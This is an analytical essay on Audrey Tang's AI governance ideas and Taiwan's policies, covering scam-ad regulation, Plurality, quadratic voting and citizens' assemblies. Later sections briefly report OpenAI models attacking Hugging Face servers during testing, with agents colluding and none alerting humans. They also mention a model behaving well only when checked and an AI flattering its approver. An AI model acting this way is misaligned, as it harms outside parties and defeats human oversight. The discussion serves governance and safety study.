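In a later speech, Tang credited the 447 participants with a different set of measures: joint liability for platforms, "know-your-customer" checks on advertisers, and slower connections for foreign platforms that broke the liability rules. None of these is among the proposals in moda's published results. The groups asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and they leaned towards anonymous digital IDs for users, but that is very different from checking who paid for an advertisement. The full transcripts may contain more.

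Two of the three measures also began before the poll. In September 2023, Tang told Lessig that platforms were already liable for losses from fake investment advertisements they had been warned about. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that by October that year, police rules gave platforms 24 hours to remove such an advertisement or pay a fine. Advertiser checks began with financial products in 2023. Regulators extended them to all advertisers in 2024 because they were frustrated with Meta's response to the first rules, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). The bill that the Cabinet approved in May included bandwidth limits, but moda has published nothing that traces them to the participants.

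The poll may therefore have contributed the rule on deepfake advertisements, and it probably helped moda persuade legislators that the public would accept stronger powers. The government would very likely have passed an anti-fraud law even without the poll.

### Did scam advertisements fall by 90%?

Tang said in the same speech that impersonation and deepfake advertisements were down by more than 90% throughout 2025. Moda gave Reuters similar figures, saying that over the past year stricter regulation had cut the rate of investment scam advertisements by 96% and of identity impersonation by 94%. Reuters did not report how the ministry had counted either.

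Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters give a much smaller number. In the company's tests, verifying advertisers led to an immediate drop of up to 29% in scam advertisements in the markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Meta tested the immediate effect of verification alone, whereas moda's figures cover a longer period in which the government also scanned Meta's advertisements with its own AI system and opened a portal for public reports.

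However, counts based on what regulators can find may be unreliable. Reuters found that Meta had searched its public advertisement library for the terms Japanese regulators were likely to use and deleted the scams that came up, then adopted the tactic for other countries. Reuters did not name Taiwan among those countries. Meta replied that removing scams from the library also removed them from its platforms.

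The improvement seems real, though its size is uncertain. A journalist who tried to place test scam advertisements on Meta's platforms could not target Taiwan because of its verification rules, according to the Taipei Times (2025). But Meta's documents also show that its system sent the blocked advertisements to users in other countries, so part of Taiwan's success came from moving the harm abroad. Scammers also kept trying in Taiwan. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs published Meta's count of 10.9 million scam advertisements removed there since March 2024, which does not include those Meta missed.

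### After Tang's departure

In April 2024, Tang told the companies that moda aimed to hold alignment assemblies at least twice a year, and moda promised similar events in its report on the poll. The ministry appears not to have held another. In November 2025, its web page on the partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project still listed no assembly from after Tang's departure. Tang's successor set out different priorities to legislators the week after being sworn in: fighting fraud, strengthening digital resilience and developing the digital economy (Taipei Times, 2024).

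The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) continued to consult, but mainly with specialists. Its *Public‑Private Collaboration to Foster Trustworthy AI Governance and Development* describes an August meeting on AI and data with experts from industry and research, which followed an earlier meeting with broad public input. Its *International AI Expert Exchange* covers a symposium on AI governance in October 2025. Neither event was a deliberative poll or a workshop like those held in 2023.

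Moda had also hoped that the assemblies would inform Taiwan's AI Basic Act, a framework law setting general principles for AI. 王 (2025), an official of the National Science and Technology Council, reports in *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* that the draft was published on 15 July 2024, about two months after Tang left, and that the Cabinet approved it on 28 August 2025. The drafters could therefore have used the results of both assemblies, but there is no documented link between those results and the Act as passed. The draft's wording is little help in finding one, because its principles, which include sustainability, human autonomy, privacy and security, are common in AI guidelines around the world. The drafters could have adopted them without consulting anyone in Taiwan.

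## Plurality and Tang's proposals for public control of AI, 2024 to 2026

After leaving the ministry in May 2024, Tang became an ambassador-at-large for Taiwan. That year, Tang and the economist Glen Weyl published *Plurality*, which gives the general theory behind the assemblies. According to the magazine Noema, Weyl founded the RadicalxChange Foundation and helps lead a research group at Microsoft. In an August 2026 talk, transcribed in SayIt's *Platform Originals* (2026), Tang reported visiting about 28 democracies in two years as ambassador, largely to help civic groups there build institutions like g0v.

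### The argument of the book

In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang use the title word to mean technology that supports collaboration across social differences. The title plays on Taiwan's word for "digital", which also means "plural". They start from a conflict in which digital technology has strengthened authoritarian surveillance and weakened democratic institutions, and democracies have responded with restrictive rules and a cautious public sector. They think the conflict was avoidable and blame it on the kinds of technology countries chose to invest in.

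They reject two visions of the future. One is centralised rule through AI. In their view, pursuing full automation leaves people little say in decisions, concentrates power and weakens the middle class. The other is techno-libertarianism, in which the public has no control over technology. They associate it with speculative cryptocurrencies, addictive social media and virtual worlds that people use to escape from society.

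In the book, Weyl and Tang judge a technology by whether it helps people decide things together, and they do not oppose AI or cryptocurrency as such. They praise the voting experiments of the Ethereum cryptocurrency community, and point out that vTaiwan's opinion maps use statistical methods often associated with AI. They also expect machine translation to help people cooperate without all having to conform to the same administrative standard.

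They emphasise the danger of concentrated power, whereas many supporters of the CAIS statement feared systems that nobody controls. The two fears can lead to opposite policies, because someone worried about concentration will want many groups to have their own models, while someone worried about loss of control may want very few to have powerful ones.

Weyl and Tang wrote the book on GitHub, a site where anyone can copy a text, change it and propose that the owners merge the changes. Contributors helped decide which changes to prioritise and merge. Tenzin Yangtso, who works with Tang, recalled writing roughly a third of the book and working with more than 70 contributors. The authors gave up their copyright, so anyone may revise, translate or sell the text. Weyl and Tang take no royalties, and they say volunteers have translated the book into more than a dozen languages.

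### Quadratic voting

In an ordinary vote, someone with a great deal at stake counts the same as someone who barely cares. Quadratic voting, one of the methods in the book, lets people express how strongly they feel. Everyone receives the same number of credits, and n votes for one proposal require n² credits, so each extra vote takes more credits than the last. A voter with 99 credits can cast 9 votes for a favourite, using 81 credits. The remaining 18 allow at most 4 votes for a second proposal, which leaves 2 credits for a single vote on each of two others.

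The nth vote costs n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 credits, so the first costs 1 and the ninth costs 17. At some point, a voter does better by spending the next credits on something else. If every vote cost one credit, people would have little reason to vote for anything but their favourite.

If 60 people mildly want a park and cast 2 votes each, while 20 people badly need a clinic and cast 9 each, the clinic wins by 180 votes to 120. It would have lost a show of hands by 60 to 20. But the majority can still win without caring as much as the minority. If each of the 60 casts 4 votes, which uses only 16 credits per person, the park wins by 240 to 180.

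Quadratic voting is vulnerable to false identities and to vote trading. One person with 81 credits can buy 9 votes for a proposal, but nine fake accounts with 9 credits each can buy 27. The method therefore depends on the secure digital identities that Weyl and Tang propose elsewhere in the book. But identity checks would not stop trading. Two people who would each have cast 9 votes for their own proposal can agree to cast 6 votes for both. Each proposal then gets 12 votes, and each person spends 72 credits instead of 81.

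### Bridging systems

A bridging system ranks content by the support it wins from people who usually disagree. Polis, which multiplies a statement's scores across groups, is one example. Another is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. Its published model predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

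The software estimates all these quantities from the ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its popularity and its helpfulness score stays low, and a note needs a high score to appear under the post. Unlike Polis, the model does not have to sort people into groups, but it still depends on finding the division that matters.

In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang (2025) offered Community Notes as a model for aligning AI, with citizens rather than companies deciding what "aligned" means. According to the project site Civic AI, Tang, Weyl and four co-authors had proposed earlier that year that social platforms reward posts that bridge communities instead of those that hold people's attention. By August 2026, Tang was helping X apply the idea. Tang said the company would use its AI model Grok, which was trained on Community Notes, to train the main feed to rank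 the posts most likely to calm a dispute highest. Tang gave no results, and said evaluating such a change took more than two or three weeks.

Cross-party agreement is a poor test of truth, since a bridging system will rank an accurate claim low if one side refuses to believe it. Asking a company's AI to judge what will calm the public is also somewhat ironic, given the book's warnings about concentrated power. Tang responds that X has published the algorithm and the method of training it, so that others can reuse them. In November, Tang (2026) argued in *AI Referees Can Help* that public AI referees could turn online debates from questions of loyalty into questions of fact.

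### The place of experts and the lessons of Uber

Weyl's view of experts was disputed before *Plurality* was published. In 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander answered Weyl's essay "Why I Am Not a Technocrat" with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, suggesting that "technocrat" might just be an unflattering name for someone who likes evidence-based policy. The objection also applies to *Plurality*, because quadratic voting and bridging measure what people want or accept, and people can be wrong about what will work. Weyl and Tang's answer is to combine voting with deliberation, using software that lets very large numbers of people hear the substance of one another's views. Taiwan's 2024 poll gives this answer some support, since many participants discussed the idea of forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms and then dropped it.

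The book's main example, the Uber consultation, needs more qualification. Weyl and Tang describe it as a conversation among thousands of people that produced a rough consensus, which the government then implemented. In the August 2026 talk, Tang agreed that people abroad told the story too simply. Participants found common ground on tax, regulation and insurance in three weeks, but Tang recalled that turning this into working rules took three years, and Uber left Taiwan for a time in between. Few drivers knew about vTaiwan, which was awkward to use on a phone, and Tang called the question of whether the participants represented them "a genuine problem".

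Tang also attributed the success to Taiwan's civic groups and research institutions rather than to the Polis software. The public trusted these organizations more than the government. This makes the method harder to export, because a country can copy Polis quickly but, as Tang conceded, cannot easily create a civic institution with more legitimacy than either major party.

### The six-pack of care

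In September 2025, Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, introduced a framework called the "6-Pack of Care" (Green and Tang, 2025). It draws on the care ethics of Joan Tronto, an American political theorist who divides care into phases, from noticing a need to finding out whether the help worked. Tang described the framework as six design principles for AI, which the University of Oxford's *6-Pack of Care* lists as attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis.

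The first four are the steps in a single act of care. Someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it, meets it competently and then checks with the person they helped. Solidarity extends this to people caring for one another as a group. Symbiosis is the most political of the six. The University of Oxford's *Civic AI* explains it as keeping AI a shared good that belongs to communities, with a sense of what is "enough" instead of endless extraction.

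The most concrete proposal is to have many small AI systems instead of one powerful system that governs everybody. Green and Tang call each small system a Kami, after the Japanese word for a spirit of a place. The Living Library's *Civic AI* quotes them as saying that a community should be able to own, inspect, correct and switch off its system. Tang therefore wants alignment to follow a local process rather than a universal standard.

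Tang attributes the lack of such systems to the way companies compete. Laboratories want their models to do well on public leaderboards, whose tests can run automatically and produce scores on the day of release. People need weeks to find out whether a model is good for their relationships, so a laboratory may never release a model that does better at this but worse on the leaderboards. This incentive is plausible, but Tang's evidence that it is already doing damage is an unmeasured impression that successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus have lost empathy.

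Local control also has limits. A community can switch off its own system but not one that somebody else runs, and a model may harm people other than those who tuned it to their own values.

### Reverse alignment

Weyl took the lead in proposing "reverse alignment", the idea that institutions must change to suit AI, just as AI must change to suit people. A coalition set out the programme in July 2026 in Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. The programme names twelve "grand challenges" in areas including democracy, science and work. RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* summarises the economic argument that a new technology pays off only when the organisations around it adapt. Weyl argued that companies were investing in AI on the scale of the railways, while society was spending very little on adapting to it.

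Tang uses "reverse alignment" with more emphasis on power. Tang describes ordinary alignment as taming AI to serve whatever people value, which is now often economic growth. Reverse alignment instead reshapes institutions to be spread out and adaptable, like the internet and neural networks. In their August talk, Tang and Yangtso described the aim more practically, saying that people should keep the ability to understand, question, modify, repair and leave the systems that affect them.

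One of Tang's proposals comes from a procurement rule moda designed, under which no supplier could provide two adjacent layers of the same system. The two suppliers have to connect their products through open standards and keep records of what passes between them, because each will want to prove that a failure was the other's fault. The customer can then find the faulty layer and replace it. Tang would apply this to AI agents by having one company make the model and another make the software that steers it. Anthropic and OpenAI currently sell both together, and Tang argued that this gives them a reason to make their steering software work worse with competitors' models.

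The rule should make it easier to change suppliers and to investigate failures that someone has noticed, but it would help less with a model that behaves well whenever anyone is checking it.

For the gravest dangers, Tang proposed a different approach, based on whether society could undo the harm. Tang wanted people to be free to experiment where mistakes are reversible, and developers to test models before deployment where they are not, as with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Tang cited a case in which OpenAI models, during internal testing, attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows a gap in the plan, because testing before deployment can't prevent harm that a model does during the tests unless the developer also contains the model securely.

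Tang's support for open models creates another difficulty, because these models are easy to alter. Governments could in theory counter AI forgeries by banning open models and allowing only a few companies' watermarked systems. Tang rejected this because a concentration of power, unlike a flood of disinformation, is irreversible. They preferred to have people treat any content without a digital signature as fake. Tang also praised a British project that had retrained Qwen, a Chinese open model, to follow the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, using far less computing power than building a model from scratch. Someone else could use the same technique to remove a model's safeguards after it had passed its tests.

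Others have raised more practical doubts. *Reverse alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the idea but said it would be difficult to carry out because it tries to change the "building blocks of society". At a RadicalxChange event in August, a minority wanted forms of political organising that did not depend on advanced computing, and saw reliance on AI as a risk in itself.

### Shared rules and a selective slowdown

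Tang returned to the CAIS statement in a Facebook post on 15 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the post, which *AI 滅世在即？* (林, 2026) reported at length, Tang recalled signing the statement in 2023 and described the safety researchers now speaking out as friends. Tang compared them to the first line of breakwaters and said they could not hold back the waves much longer.

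The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tang doubted that voluntary promises would be enough, because competitors would overtake any company that stopped first. The post's model for shared rules was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Tang argued that investors made managers switch refrigerants only after the treaty set dates for phasing out the old ones.

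This position is firmer than Tang's in 2023, when they expected nuclear-style controls to gain about two years and preferred cybersecurity methods. The reasoning about competition is sound, but the treaty covered identifiable chemicals that were made in factories and that industry could replace with substitutes. Tang's post, as 林 reports it, did not specify which kinds of AI should have an end date or how inspectors would detect a violation. Both questions are harder to answer because AI is easy to copy, as Tang had stressed to Lessig.

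Tang also recommended steps people could take before any treaty, just as shoppers could once choose a refrigerator that did not harm the ozone layer. Tang advised using small models for everyday tasks, including ones that run offline on a phone, and keeping work in a form that makes it easy to change models. Tang also advised against working alone with an AI, and suggested bringing it into group chats and shared documents, asking it to explain each decision, and letting anyone who saw a problem call a halt.

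The second recommendation responds to the Hugging Face attack, in which Tang wrote that hundreds of AI agents had conspired and none had tried to tell a human. It also reflects a worry from the August talk that an AI can learn to please the one person who approves its work until the approval means nothing. Having colleagues present should help with that problem, but they could have stopped the attack only if they had been able to see what the agents were doing and understand it in time. Neither recommendation directly restrains a laboratory training a more powerful model.

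Six days later, Tang (2026) sounded more relaxed in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*. Tang told the Japanese television programme that growing AI capability was good in itself, and that the question was whether society could check for damage fast enough to keep up. Tang said this did not mean that "everything needs to slow down", and compared AI tools to means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets. In Tang's view, translation was known to be safe and should speed up, while computing power intended for "unknown territory" should go to safer uses instead.

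The interview and the post are consistent, because Tang's main concern in both was general-purpose AI. A system that only predicts how proteins fold, or only folds clothes, is far easier to test than one with no fixed purpose. If governments redirected computing power as Tang suggested, development of the most advanced general-purpose models would slow greatly or stop. That is close to what many campaigners for a pause want, though Tang describes it as a change of direction. It would also disrupt some of the uses Tang wants to speed up, since people now rely on general-purpose models for translation and many other tasks.

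Tang was more interested in irreversible harm of any kind than in extinction. Tang said that if an AI destroyed the tools countries use to work together online, the next pandemic could do dozens of times more damage. Tang had chosen information integrity as the subject of the 2024 assembly for the same reason.

### The case for citizens' assemblies

On 7 October 2026 the legal website Lawfare published *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an interview with Tang. In the introduction, Frazier observed that demand for AI regulation had surged but that it was still unclear what the rules should be and who should make them. Opinion polls could indicate only broadly how the public might judge particular proposals.

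Tang wants assemblies to bind AI systems as well as collect better opinions. In what Tang calls "alignment by process", the people most affected by a system meet under commitments made in advance, with political protection from someone in office and a record of their discussions. The system must then keep to what they agreed. People can join, audit or leave the process at any time, which Tang argues makes the system's rules and results answerable to them.

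Taiwan's 2024 poll had a minister's protection and a record of the discussions, but people could not join whenever they wanted. Political protection depends on who is in office, and moda seems to have held no more assemblies after Tang left. The right to leave is most useful when people have another service to move to. It offers little protection against an AI system that can harm people who never used it. For those dangers, Tang's proposals still depend on governments agreeing to shared rules.
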